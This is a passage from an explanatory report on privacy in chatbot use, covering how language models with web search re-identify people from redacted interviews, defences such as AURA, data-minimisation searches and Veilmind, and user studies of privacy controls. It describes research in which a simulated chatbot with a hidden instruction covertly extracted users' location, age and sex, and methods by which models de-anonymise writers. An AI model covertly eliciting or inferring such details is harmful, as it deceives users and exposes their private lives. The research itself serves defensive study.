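The first two rates are high because the researchers chose interviews that contained good clues. The shares of all 125 scientists are lower, but they are minimums, since other scientists might also be identifiable. Even 3.4% probably overstates the risk for most chatbot messages. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and scientists publish their projects under their own names, whereas there is no public document to match with Joan's appeal.

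Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of names. The researchers compared transcripts with publications by hand, and Lermen and colleagues found contradictions in two of their model's 11 answers. Wen and Li required agreement between runs, but that would not catch a mistake the model makes every time.

Lermen and colleagues also tested a model on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the team removed the links and other direct identifiers, the model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. The team notes that people who link a forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

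Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Their consent is relevant to whether Anthropic treated them fairly, but it doesn't make the redaction more effective. Some participants had doubted their own skills or criticised colleagues, which they might not have done under their own names.

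The low cost also matters in law, because the GDPR's test for anonymous data takes cost and time into account. A description of someone's published work would be hard to defend as anonymous when a four-minute search for less than a dollar can identify the person. According to Krčo and colleagues, the ICO already tells organisations in its guidance to consider what language models can do.

### AgentDoxx and the limits of masking

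To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed to know who the subject of each interview was. They found 822 people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The team removed direct identifiers and blocked the original Reddit pages from the search results. The best five of 15 combinations of models and settings named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

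Joan would have qualified for this test only if she had a public page about herself. The largest groups were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors and actors, and results varied widely among them. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because many actors share the same film credits. Switching off web search didn't remove the risk for well-documented people, since three of the models still identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from their training alone.

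Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. That person could then be blamed for opinions they never expressed.

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects had already been identified by at least one of 12 set-ups. Presidio lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. That figure is so high partly because the sample excludes the 316 interviews whose subjects no model had identified, and because one success among 12 attempts was enough. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because the team had already removed the direct identifiers. The remaining clues were mostly in ordinary wording, such as a job described alongside a project and a span of years.

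### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

In 2024, Staab and colleagues proposed using an attacker's own methods as a defence. In their system, one model infers the writer's attributes and lists the clues it used. A second model rewrites those passages, and the first repeats the inference on the new text. On 426 Reddit profiles, five rounds with GPT-4 reduced the attacker's accuracy from 86.7% to 41.6%, compared with 66.3% after masking with Azure. Fifty human raters found the rewritten text much easier to read than Azure's.

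GPT-4 was the attacker in both the rewriting and the final test, which may have made the rewriting look more effective than it is. But Llama 3.1 70B, which people with powerful enough hardware can run themselves, rewrote the texts almost as well. Some of the attacker's remaining accuracy came from the topic alone. For example, a model will guess that someone writing about shades of lipstick is a woman, even after a rewrite has removed every mention of her sex.

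The method works much worse without a good list of what to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact attributes in RAT-Bench, the attacker identified 2% of people from plainly stated details and 18% from non-standard ones. With the general list that Presidio uses, these figures rose to 56% and 84%, worse than the average of the 12 simpler tools.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) describes AURA, a system meant to solve this. A model with web search first reads the interview and adds any details that might identify the interviewee to a basic list of eight attributes. AURA then writes several replacements for the risky passages and picks the version that reveals least.

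The team tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they had already linked to a person or a small group. The ranges in the table cover three attacking models and, for AURA, different rewriting models. "Information kept" is the share of linked facts about the interviewee and their views that another model could still recover.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
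| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| Staab and colleagues' rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, same eight attributes for everyone | 3 to 14 | 72.7% to 74.7% |
| AURA, list fitted to each person | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0% |

Fitting the list of attributes to each person seems to account for most of the improvement in privacy. When AURA and the older method used the same eight attributes and the same underlying model, they performed almost equally, averaging 10.7 and 11 identifications. The sample is small, so even a result of zero out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of about 6%. AURA has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attacker might find clues that these three missed.

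AURA would suit a researcher preparing interviews for publication better than it would suit Joan. Its first step searches the web for clues from the original text, so some of those clues would leave her laptop before the software hides anything.

Summarising a conversation also removes clues, but less selectively. When Krčo and colleagues replaced each conversation with a summary of at most two sentences, the attacker identified only 4% of people, even from details that the originals stated plainly. A summary would be useless for someone who wants a contract translated, but "the user wants to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for multiple sclerosis infusions" might be enough for a cloud model to draft Joan's letter. PAPILLON's local model writes requests roughly like this one.

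### Misleading the attacker with false details

A filter can also mislead attackers by adding false clues about attributes such as age or income. *IncogniText* (2024) describes a system that does this. Attackers guessed fewer attributes correctly against it than against the other methods tested. The text scored lower for usefulness because the grading model treated the false clues as hallucinations, or invented facts. That penalty matters less in a private request, because the user knows which details were changed.

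Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones, which cut the average success rate of attackers with web search from 75.1% to 34.2%. All 12 attacker set-ups failed on 44 interviews, but at least one still succeeded on each of the remaining 69%. Several models detected contradictions between the details, attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original answer. Wen and Li's software also had a list of true facts about each person, which an ordinary filter wouldn't have.

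Removing the risky passages worked about as well and didn't require false statements. Wen and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model on records of earlier attacks to find the wording that had identified people. Blanking out those passages reduced the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%. A model of that size can run on a good laptop, but nobody has yet shown that this one works on text unlike its training interviews.

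False details can also make the assistant's answer wrong. If Joan's filter replaced her town with one in another state, the assistant might cite the wrong insurance rules. A made-up description may also fit a real person, who could then attract an attacker's attention.

### A stranger with leaked text, and a provider that knows the account

The attackers in all these tests start without knowing who wrote the text. A thief who stole chats but not account records would be in the same position, as would an outside reviewer who receives a chat without the user's account details. For them, the size of the group matters. If the thief also has the account records, Joan's email address is next to her message, so the thief doesn't need to work out who wrote it.

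The provider can use its account records to link each message to one person, so filtering doesn't hide a user from the company, even if it replaces her name with [NAME1] or her age with "in my fifties". To stay anonymous to the provider, she would need a service that separates messages from accounts, as Apple's relay is meant to do.

Joan therefore has to hide different things from a thief who has only the text and from the provider. To protect herself from the thief, she should make her town, age and employer vague. She can leave in the diagnosis, because it does her little harm if nobody can connect it to her. Being vague about her town does almost nothing to protect her from the provider, so she should instead leave out her illness when the task doesn't require it, though her appeal does.

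The provider can also combine messages. Joan might mention her job in one chat, her age in another and a local clinic in a third. A filter that checks each message separately could pass all three, even though only she fits all three details. Anyone who steals her whole history gets the same combination, so the group-size calculation should cover everything in the account.

A chatbot could also steer a conversation to learn more. In 2023 Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where users lived and their age and sex. It got 59.2% of these attributes right, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated ones. The experiment shows that a dishonest operator could do this, but it is not evidence that any major provider does.

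The provider already knows which account each conversation came from, so it can profile users without identifying them from the text. If Joan asks about wheelchair ramps, a filter will find no name or number to remove, and the provider can still add an interest in mobility aids to her profile.

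## How much can be removed before answers get worse?

A provider can't add a fact to Joan's profile if she never sends it. But she can leave out only what the answer doesn't depend on, and most filters guess at what that is. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured it. They treated data minimisation as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the version of a message that reveals least while the answer stays good enough. In symbols, the software looks for a list of actions, a, that will

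maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

Here x is the original message, and a specifies whether to redact, abstract or keep each sensitive detail. The cloud model F answers the changed message, τ(x; a), and R puts the original details back into the answer. Util is the quality of the restored answer, which has to reach the threshold γ. Priv is how private the changed message is.

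Zhou and colleagues fixed the quality first, requiring the answer to be as good as the one to the original message. Preempt instead sets a privacy limit and lets the quality of the answer vary.

### Searching for the least revealing message

Each detail has three possible actions, so a message with three details has 27 versions, and one with ten has 59,049. The software avoids testing them all by working in two stages. Suppose Joan types, "I leave for Oslo on 26 January and land on 27 January. Which museums should I visit, and what should I pack?"

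In the first stage, the software changes one detail at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Detail | If redacted | If abstracted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | The answer names no museums | With "a city in Norway", the museums might be in Bergen | Must stay |
| 26 January | Good answer | Good answer | Can change |
| 27 January | Good answer | Good answer | Can change |

Both changes to "Oslo" ruin the answer, so the software freezes it. That leaves two dates and nine versions.

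The second stage starts with the most private of the nine versions, in which both dates are redacted. With nothing to indicate the season, the cloud model gives packing advice for the whole year, so this version fails. The software then relaxes one action by one step, turning "26 January" into "late January" while the other date stays redacted. The model recommends winter boots, the answer passes, and the search stops.

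The first stage alone would have given the wrong result. Each date seemed unnecessary only because the other one was still in the message.

When there are several versions to try, the software starts with the most private. A 7-billion-parameter model ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It agreed with human raters on 71% of 150 test pairs, and on 89% of the 73 pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another. People often disagree about which of two messages reveals more, so the ranking is partly subjective.

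In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for a trip from Houston to San Francisco and Yosemite National Park. The search kept "Yosemite National Park", abstracted both cities, and redacted "California" and the two dates. Redacting "California" counts as a success, even though anyone who knows where Yosemite is can still infer the state.

### What GPT-5 could do without

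The team ran the search on 533 prompts. Of these, 315 were open-ended requests from WildChat and ShareGPT, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Each request contained at least three kinds of personal information. The other 218 prompts were multiple-choice questions from medical exams and legal cases. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model had to pick the right option five times out of five.

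Nine models took part. The table shows what the search did with the details in open-ended prompts for six of them.

| Model answering | Redacted | Abstracted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| EXAONE Deep, 32 billion | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
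| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models need less information. This is useful because people tend to take sensitive problems to the strongest cloud models. EXAONE is an exception, since it needed more information than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. The smallest model's figure may also be partly an artefact. Its answers are probably erratic, so changing the prompt could worsen an answer even if the missing detail didn't matter.

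An earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, October 2025) lists the results by type of detail. In the ShareGPT prompts, GPT-5 could do without 94% of names and 96% of organisations, but only 78% of dates and times and 69% of places. Joan's name is therefore easy to leave out, but her town is more likely to matter to the answer, and it also does more than most details to single her out.

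Even more could be redacted from the multiple-choice questions, 97.1% of details for GPT-5, but these results deserve less trust. In the medical questions, the search redacted 709 of the 743 health details and GPT-5 still chose the right answers, although a doctor could hardly diagnose a patient from what was left. The answer options may have helped. The team had also kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, answered correctly five times in a row. Such questions may be easy, or the models may have seen them in training, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues say future work should examine. The open-ended figures are a better guide for Joan's appeal, because no model can have memorised the answer to it.

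### Recovering what the search removed

A capable model might work out the missing details from the rest of the message. To test this, the team gave the shortened prompts to Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked them to guess each original detail. They recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of redacted details, depending on the dataset, and between 5.6% and 14.9% of abstracted ones. GPT-5 did little better when it tried this on its own shortened prompts.

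When the attackers instead had to find details of a given type, such as a name or a job, the search made them much less accurate. In the WildChat prompts, their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time before the search and never afterwards. For occupations, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 8.0%.

These attackers had to give the original wording, so a close guess, such as the right county for a town, may not have counted. They also had no web search, which in other experiments let models identify people from ordinary wording even after names were removed. The low recovery rates show that the removed details are hard to restore from the message alone, but the writer may still be identifiable.

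### Asking a model to choose

The search is too slow for everyday use, so a practical filter would have to decide in one step. Zhou and colleagues gave models a message with the sensitive details already marked and asked them to choose, for each detail, the most private action that wouldn't harm the answer. The table compares these choices with the search results for the same model on the ShareGPT prompts. Each cell gives the shares of details redacted, abstracted and kept.

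| Model | Search | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% / 10% / 7% | 14% / 56% / 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% / 13% / 17% | 1% / 54% / 45% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63% / 15% / 22% | 1% / 99% / 0% |

All three models abstracted many details that they could have removed. Qwen, the only one that would fit on Joan's laptop, abstracted almost everything. This would reveal too much in most cases and make some answers worse, since 22% of the details had to stay unchanged.

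Zhou and colleagues argue that the preference for abstraction is built into the models, because it persisted when they removed the instructions about which action to prefer. This is only partly true for GPT-5. Its redactions on the medical questions rose from 54.6% to 82.8% when the team dropped one clause telling it to prefer a stronger action only if quality was unchanged. Better instructions might therefore help some models.

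The result raises doubts about PAPILLON and other systems that rely on a local model to judge what the cloud model needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the search results to train a small model for this job, and they want providers to release one with each cloud model. One small model might work for several cloud models, because they can often do without the same details. Of the ShareGPT details that either GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 could do without, 85% were unnecessary for both. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the overlap was 75%.

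### How far to trust the 85.7%

A language model judged whether each open-ended answer was good enough, and it could make a mistake on any of the many versions the search tried. The software starts with the most private version and stops at the first pass, so one mistaken pass ends the search early and makes too many details look unnecessary. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human raters about 94% of the time when the raters were unanimous, but only about 69% when the team also included cases where just three of five raters agreed.

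A separate study with 90 people suggests that these errors did little damage. GPT-4o scored answers out of ten against the original answer, which counted as ten. The participants then compared each answer with the original without relying on GPT-4o's score.

| Lowest score allowed | Preferred original answer | Preferred answer to shortened prompt | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.6% | 30.5% | 36.8% |
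| 9 | 42.5% | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 44.1% | 27.8% | 28.1% |

At the strictest setting, people liked the two answers about equally. They noticed when the score was allowed to drop by one point, so there is little room to trade quality for more privacy.

GPT-4o also found the sensitive details and wrote the abstractions. The 85.7% is a share of only the details it found. Any it missed went to the answering model and are not included in the figure. A detector on Joan's laptop would probably miss more.

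The largest obstacle to using the search is that it has to send the original message to the cloud model to get an answer for comparison. Its first stage also sends versions with only one detail changed. Joan's short question about Oslo would take nine requests, and the first would contain everything she wanted to hide. The search can therefore measure how much a message could have left out, or produce training data from messages that are already public, but it can't protect a new message.

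The search also doesn't always find the true minimum. Some versions the models chose themselves were more private than the search's and still passed, especially on open-ended prompts, so the real share of unnecessary details could be slightly higher than 85.7%.

### The same detail in different tasks

Joan can't tell from an average over all prompts which of her details matter. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* by removing one fact at a time from 384 prompts. Each prompt contained exactly five sensitive statements, such as "the user is a nurse", so that prompts with more personal information wouldn't distort the comparison.

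Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each prompt with and without the statement. A reward model, trained to score answers roughly as people would, graded both answers. The table shows some of the average changes in score. The scale has no natural unit, so only the relative sizes of the changes are meaningful.

| Information removed | Type of request | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Family, friends or colleagues | Carrying out a task | −14.25 |
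| Health | Personal support | −5.78 |
| Family, friends or colleagues | Personal support | −2.07 |
| Health | Analysis | +0.12 |
| Health | Carrying out a task | +0.19 |
| Finances | Looking up information | +0.56 |

Health information mattered a great deal when users wanted support but, on average, made no difference when they wanted a task done. The reverse was true of information about other people. If Joan asks for a seating plan, the assistant needs to know who is married to whom, but not that she is ill. The small gains at the bottom of the table may mean that unnecessary details distract the model, though they could easily be due to chance.

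Some of these averages are based on very few cases. Only 3% of the sensitive statements in the full collection of 9,757 prompts concern health. If the 384 prompts have a similar mix, about ten health statements appeared in requests to carry out a task.

The categories are also too broad to use as rules. Liu and colleagues give an insurance appeal as an example of a request that requires a diagnosis. Software that classed Joan's appeal as a task to carry out and then followed the average would delete the one medical fact her letter must include.

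### When a gap is better than a false detail

Liu and colleagues repeated the test, but replaced each statement with a realistic, more common one of the same type instead of removing it. For health information in requests to carry out a task, answers scored about 14 points lower with replacement than with removal. Removing the information had made almost no difference, so nearly all of the loss came from the false replacement.

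When a fact is missing, a model can write a general answer, leave a blank or ask the user, but a false fact gives it no reason to do any of these. If Joan's filter changed multiple sclerosis to arthritis, the assistant would argue confidently for the wrong treatment.

Substitution did slightly better than removal when the form of the answer mattered more than the facts. In requests for personal support, replacing health information scored 1.64 points better than removing it. Suppose Joan writes that she hasn't slept since her diagnosis. She might get tips about caffeine if the software removes the illness, but she would still get a sympathetic reply if it substitutes another one. Replacing financial details scored 1.33 points better than removing them in requests for help with a problem. An invented salary lets the model show how to work out a budget, and Joan can redo the sums with her real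 salary. Both advantages are small next to the 14-point penalty, so removal is safer when the software can't identify the type of request.

The team also removed statements in pairs and compared the joint loss with the sum of the two separate losses:

interaction = change from removing both − (change from removing A + change from removing B)

Health combined with interests and beliefs scored −6.05, meaning that losing both did more harm than expected from losing each separately. Habits combined with relationships scored +4.14. Liu and colleagues take a positive score as a sign that two statements overlap, as "student" and "studying" do.

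But the paper's own formula gives overlapping details a negative score. Joan's two flight dates overlap, so removing either one doesn't make the answer worse, but removing both makes it much worse. A positive score fits better with two facts that the answer needs together, because once one is removed, removing the other makes little difference. The paper's advice to remove overlapping details together is still sound for privacy, since either one can reveal the other, but these scores don't show which details overlap.

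### Veilmind-4B

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into written guidelines for a 4-billion-parameter model called Veilmind-4B, which is small enough for a laptop. They trained it on examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Veilmind works in three steps:

1. It lists the sensitive statements in the message.
2. It decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, based on the type of request, and rewrites the message.
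3. It revises the cloud model's answer using the original details.

The user can choose a mode that favours privacy or one that favours the quality of the answer.

In one of the team's examples, a user asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind asked the cloud model about travelling from "a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy", and the model recommended the ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. Veilmind then wrote a route from Belgrade that used this ferry, but wrongly said the ferry crossed the Strait of Otranto, which is well south of that crossing. The team's evaluation gave the answer full marks. A small model that revises an answer can add mistakes, and an automatic judge may miss them.

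The next table gives results for 200 prompts the team had checked by hand, and for the messages Li and colleagues collected to test PAPILLON. "Good" is the share of answers at least as good as the answer to the original message. "Leaked" is the share of sensitive information still in the rewritten message.

| Method | Team's prompts: good / leaked | PAPILLON's messages: good / leaked |
|---|---|---|
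| PAPILLON, optimised | 24.0% / 32.3% | 24.9% / 2.8% |
| PUFT, adapting to context | 48.0% / 42.4% | 25.0% / 6.1% |
| Same 4-billion model without training, privacy mode | 65.5% / 52.6% | 57.0% / 16.0% |
| Veilmind, privacy mode | 66.0% / 40.5% | 58.1% / 14.8% |
| Veilmind, quality mode | 87.0% / 72.8% | 77.1% / 49.1% |

Veilmind kept far more of the answer quality than PAPILLON but also leaked more. On Veilmind's own prompts, switching from privacy mode to quality mode made another 21% of the answers good but exposed another 32% of the sensitive statements. In privacy mode, training reduced leakage by 12 points on those prompts but by only about one point on PAPILLON's messages.

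The quality figures may favour Veilmind because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both taught it and judged the answers, so Veilmind could have learned to produce answers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash rates highly. PAPILLON's score of 24.9% is also far below the 85.5% that Li and colleagues reported. Different models and a different judge could explain much of that gap, so the table doesn't show how good users would find any of these systems.

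### Why one study removes so much more than the other

GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of details left unchanged, yet Veilmind's privacy mode left 40.5% of sensitive statements in the message. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Zhou and colleagues counted items such as names, dates and places, while Liu and colleagues counted every statement that reveals something about the user, such as an interest in scenic routes in the Belgrade example. Veilmind hid that interest by asking for the "most interesting" route instead. But such statements are often part of the question, so they are harder than names to remove without changing what the user asks.

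Veilmind also gets only one attempt, whereas the search can try many versions. In the team's tests, it found only 72.7% of the sensitive statements. Those it misses usually go to the cloud, unless the rewriting happens to remove them.

The two sets of results are compatible. The open-ended prompts in the search contained about 6.4 details each, and GPT-5 needed 14.3% of them in exact or abstracted form, or about one per prompt. Most details in most messages are therefore unnecessary, but redacting all of them often ruins the answer because it also removes the one the model needs. Liu and colleagues' results show that a fixed list can't identify that detail, because it may be the illness in one request and a sister's name in the next.

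Joan can do something like the second stage of the search by hand. She could start with "Draft an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for an infusion", add her diagnosis if the letter is too general, and then add the insurer's reason for refusing. Unlike the software, she never has to send the full message for comparison. But she has to recognise a poor answer, which is hard when she doesn't know the subject. If she leaves out that her insurance comes through the hospital, the letter might cite the wrong appeal rules and still read well.

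## Do people use the controls, and do they share less?

Few people will trim a message detail by detail, as Joan could, when all they want is a letter. Supporters of user-facing privacy tools think software can make trimming quick enough that people will do it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues argue in *Rescriber* (2024) that a company cleaning up data after it arrives can't know which details each person considers sensitive. Joan might be happy to name her hospital but want to hide her illness, and someone else might feel the opposite. A tool that highlights both details before she sends the message lets her decide.

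Critics reply that people can't manage privacy controls well. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), users reported telling an assistant more than they meant to while distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated. People in that state are unlikely to weigh up a privacy setting, and some assistants don't offer one. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers and found that all of them trained on chats by default. Most required users to opt out, and some offered no opt-out.

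Much of this dispute is about facts researchers can check. Surveys record what people say they do, and laboratory sessions show what they do while a researcher watches. Records from real accounts would be better evidence than either, but few are public.

### What people say they do

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The invitation didn't mention privacy, so it shouldn't have attracted only people who already cared about it. About 31% said they had deleted their chat history, and 27% said they had removed sensitive details from prompts. Only 15 people (7%) had opted out of training.

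Lack of awareness probably explains only part of the opt-out's low uptake. Only 61 of the 211 participants knew about it, and at most 15 of those 61 used it. If everyone had known and behaved like this group, uptake would have risen from 7% to about 25%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who care about privacy are more likely to discover the setting. About 74% of participants were at most slightly concerned about training, so many may have left training on because they didn't mind it.

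An account with training switched on therefore doesn't always mean that the control failed. It doesn't show that the user consented either, because most of these people didn't know they had a choice.

People tend to express more concern about privacy when the question is general. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate their agreement with statements on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average rating was 88.7 for the statement that privacy is important and 63.6 for the statement that they had privacy concerns about ChatGPT conversations.

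Awareness of the opt-out was lower still in a larger survey. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly. In mid-2024, 14% knew they could opt out of training and 77% weren't sure. The survey also covered how often people edit sensitive details out of their messages:

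| Answer | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Enters nothing sensitive | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always edits | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Sometimes or rarely edits | 30.2% | 24.5% |
| Never edits | 18.8% | 25.8% |

The first row is hard to believe, because more than 90% of users in the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected had eventually revealed something personal. Those were different people, and the definition of personal data was broad, which may explain some of the gap. Grosse and Ebert suggest another reason, which is that someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of it as entering sensitive information.

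In an August 2026 survey by DuckDuckGo, which offers a rival private chatbot, 53% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that companies use chats for training, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) measured how willing people were to use a chatbot for emotional support when it came with different privacy controls. They were most willing when it offered deletion or anonymity. Compared with deletion-based controls, the odds of greater willingness were about 69% lower with a training opt-out and about 75% lower when everything was processed on the user's own device.

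Local processing protects users far better than a delete button, but participants found it technically complex, and many were confused about how training works. Few had used the opt-out or local processing in earlier emotional conversations (14% of those who saw the opt-out and 4% of those who saw local processing). Because participants were judging a hypothetical chatbot, their answers show which controls sound reassuring but not which ones people would use.

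### What account records show

Providers could count how many people opt out, open a temporary chat or review their memory page, but these numbers can't be worked out from the usage data that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *Data download* describes a sample of 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2024 to December 2025. It excludes users who opted out of training and omits deleted content, so the people who use these controls most are missing from the data.

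Donated chat histories have a similar gap, because they leave out temporary chats. They do record what people asked ChatGPT to remember or forget. Such requests produced only 4% of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined, but a few very active accounts can skew that figure. Of the 65 participants with memory entries, 25 had made at least one such request.

The histories don't show whether anyone opened the settings page to check the result. Checking matters because a memory entry can go beyond what the user said. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. If Joan's neighbour asked about a week of dizziness, the assistant might save a note about a balance disorder, and the neighbour would have to open the memory page to correct it.

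### Highlighting details before the message goes

If people rarely look for a control, a tool can show them one when they are about to send a message. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo tested this in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), with ten computer science students using a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The students summarised texts, searched long documents and drafted emails, using material planted with personal details. They didn't know the study was about privacy.

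In the first session, the students used the ordinary interface. In the second, one to four days later, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever they tried to send a name, email address, phone number, postal address, Social Security number or date of birth. They could redact, substitute or abstract each detail, or send it unchanged. The panel also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's training and memory settings.

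Without the panel, the students concentrated on the task. None anonymised anything or used the built-in settings, although these were in the menu throughout. With the panel, eight of the ten explored the settings and five used at least one. The students also began to consider context when deciding what to protect, and some edited details by hand.

The difference is striking for such a small group, but the panel always came in the second session, when the students already knew the kind of task. The panel could also find every instance of the six types of detail because the researchers had planted them, an advantage no real filter has. The researchers left health and financial details unflagged to see whether students would protect those without being prompted.

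A second paper on the panel, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo's *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), looks for lasting effects. At least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after, students explained in their own words what counts as sensitive, why it matters and what they could do about it. Every student used the panel, so the study can't separate its effect from the effects of the tasks and the repeated questions. Being able to explain the opt-out a week later also doesn't mean that a student will use it.

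Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the detector is imperfect. Their Rescriber extension highlights personal details in ChatGPT's message box and lets the user redact each one or replace it with something more general. Twelve ChatGPT users tried two versions, one using GPT-4o in the cloud and the other using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a Mac Mini. Each person used the tool on an invented message and a real one of their own.

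Both versions reduced unnecessary disclosure in every message. GPT-4o caught more, so people using it removed more. But participants rated the two versions about equally and were about as willing to adopt one as the other. They said their trust depended on whether the tool found everything and treated each detail consistently. They cared more about missed details than false alarms.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues take the similar ratings as a sign that small local models are good enough for this job. But participants said they valued completeness and still gave similar ratings to a less complete tool, perhaps because they didn't notice the details it failed to highlight. With 12 people, a real difference in opinion could also have gone undetected.

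### Editing with and without suggestions

*Disclose with Care* describes a much larger experiment, which compared people who had help from software with people who did not. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject some found awkward. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. A second group could freely edit the transcript first. The third could also edit, but a language model highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

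Free editing didn't reliably protect people, because some used it to elaborate on their answers and revealed something new. For example, someone might reread her message, decide that it sounds abrupt, and add that she has worked on the same ward since 2009.

The group that received suggestions removed significantly more identifying information. Their edits were small, mostly to names, times, places and employers. Their answers stayed as relevant and clear as those of the other groups, so the researchers lost little of what they wanted to know.

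All three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, including the people who could not edit anything. A provider therefore learns little about how well its controls protect users by asking them whether they feel in control.

The experiment is good evidence that suggestions work better than an empty editing box, but its setting differs from Joan's. Participants edited the transcript after the interview, before researchers saw it. A cloud assistant's provider receives each message as soon as the person sends it, so the suggestions would have to appear before then, when people are in more of a hurry.

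### Clues that people overlook

These tools mostly flag explicit details. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) studied what people do about facts that a model can infer. They showed 240 American adults short comments from which a language model could infer one fact about the writer, such as age, income or occupation. Participants judged which of eight facts a model could infer, then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the comment to hide that fact.

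Participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting the risk. They identified the right fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. More than 60% recognised when a comment revealed a location or a relationship, but only 21% recognised when it revealed an occupation. Daily chatbot users did no better than occasional users.

Participants who rewrote comments to hide a personal fact succeeded in 28% of cases. One comment said that people respected the writer more for driving them around, from which a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. In a comment praising an MBA, one participant hid the qualification by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", while another deleted a different word and did not hide it.

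Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Hid the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 59.7% | 36.5% |
| Deleting words | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| Making a detail more general | 19.4% | 66.7% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11.3% | 71.4% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 9.7% | 58.3% |

The success rates are inflated because the team chose a sample with roughly as many successes as failures, but the comparison between strategies is still useful. Rewording was the most popular strategy and the least effective, since it changes the sentence but keeps the information. The differences among the other strategies are small, and only about 14 rewrites added ambiguity.

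On the same comments, ChatGPT succeeded in 50% of cases, but using it would mean sending the original text to the cloud. Rescriber found something to change in 78% of the comments. Among those, redaction hid the fact 24% of the time, and abstraction did so 12% of the time. For example, abstraction changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married. Rescriber's designers built it to find explicit details, so this test went beyond its intended use. But a user who sees no more highlights could easily assume that nothing revealing is left.

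The task was easier than real life in that participants knew which fact to hide, whereas nobody tells Joan that her question about shift patterns suggests she is a nurse. But it may have been harder in another way, because the comments were synthetic, and people might recognise clues about themselves more readily or try harder to remove them.

### Choosing what an assistant shouldn't remember

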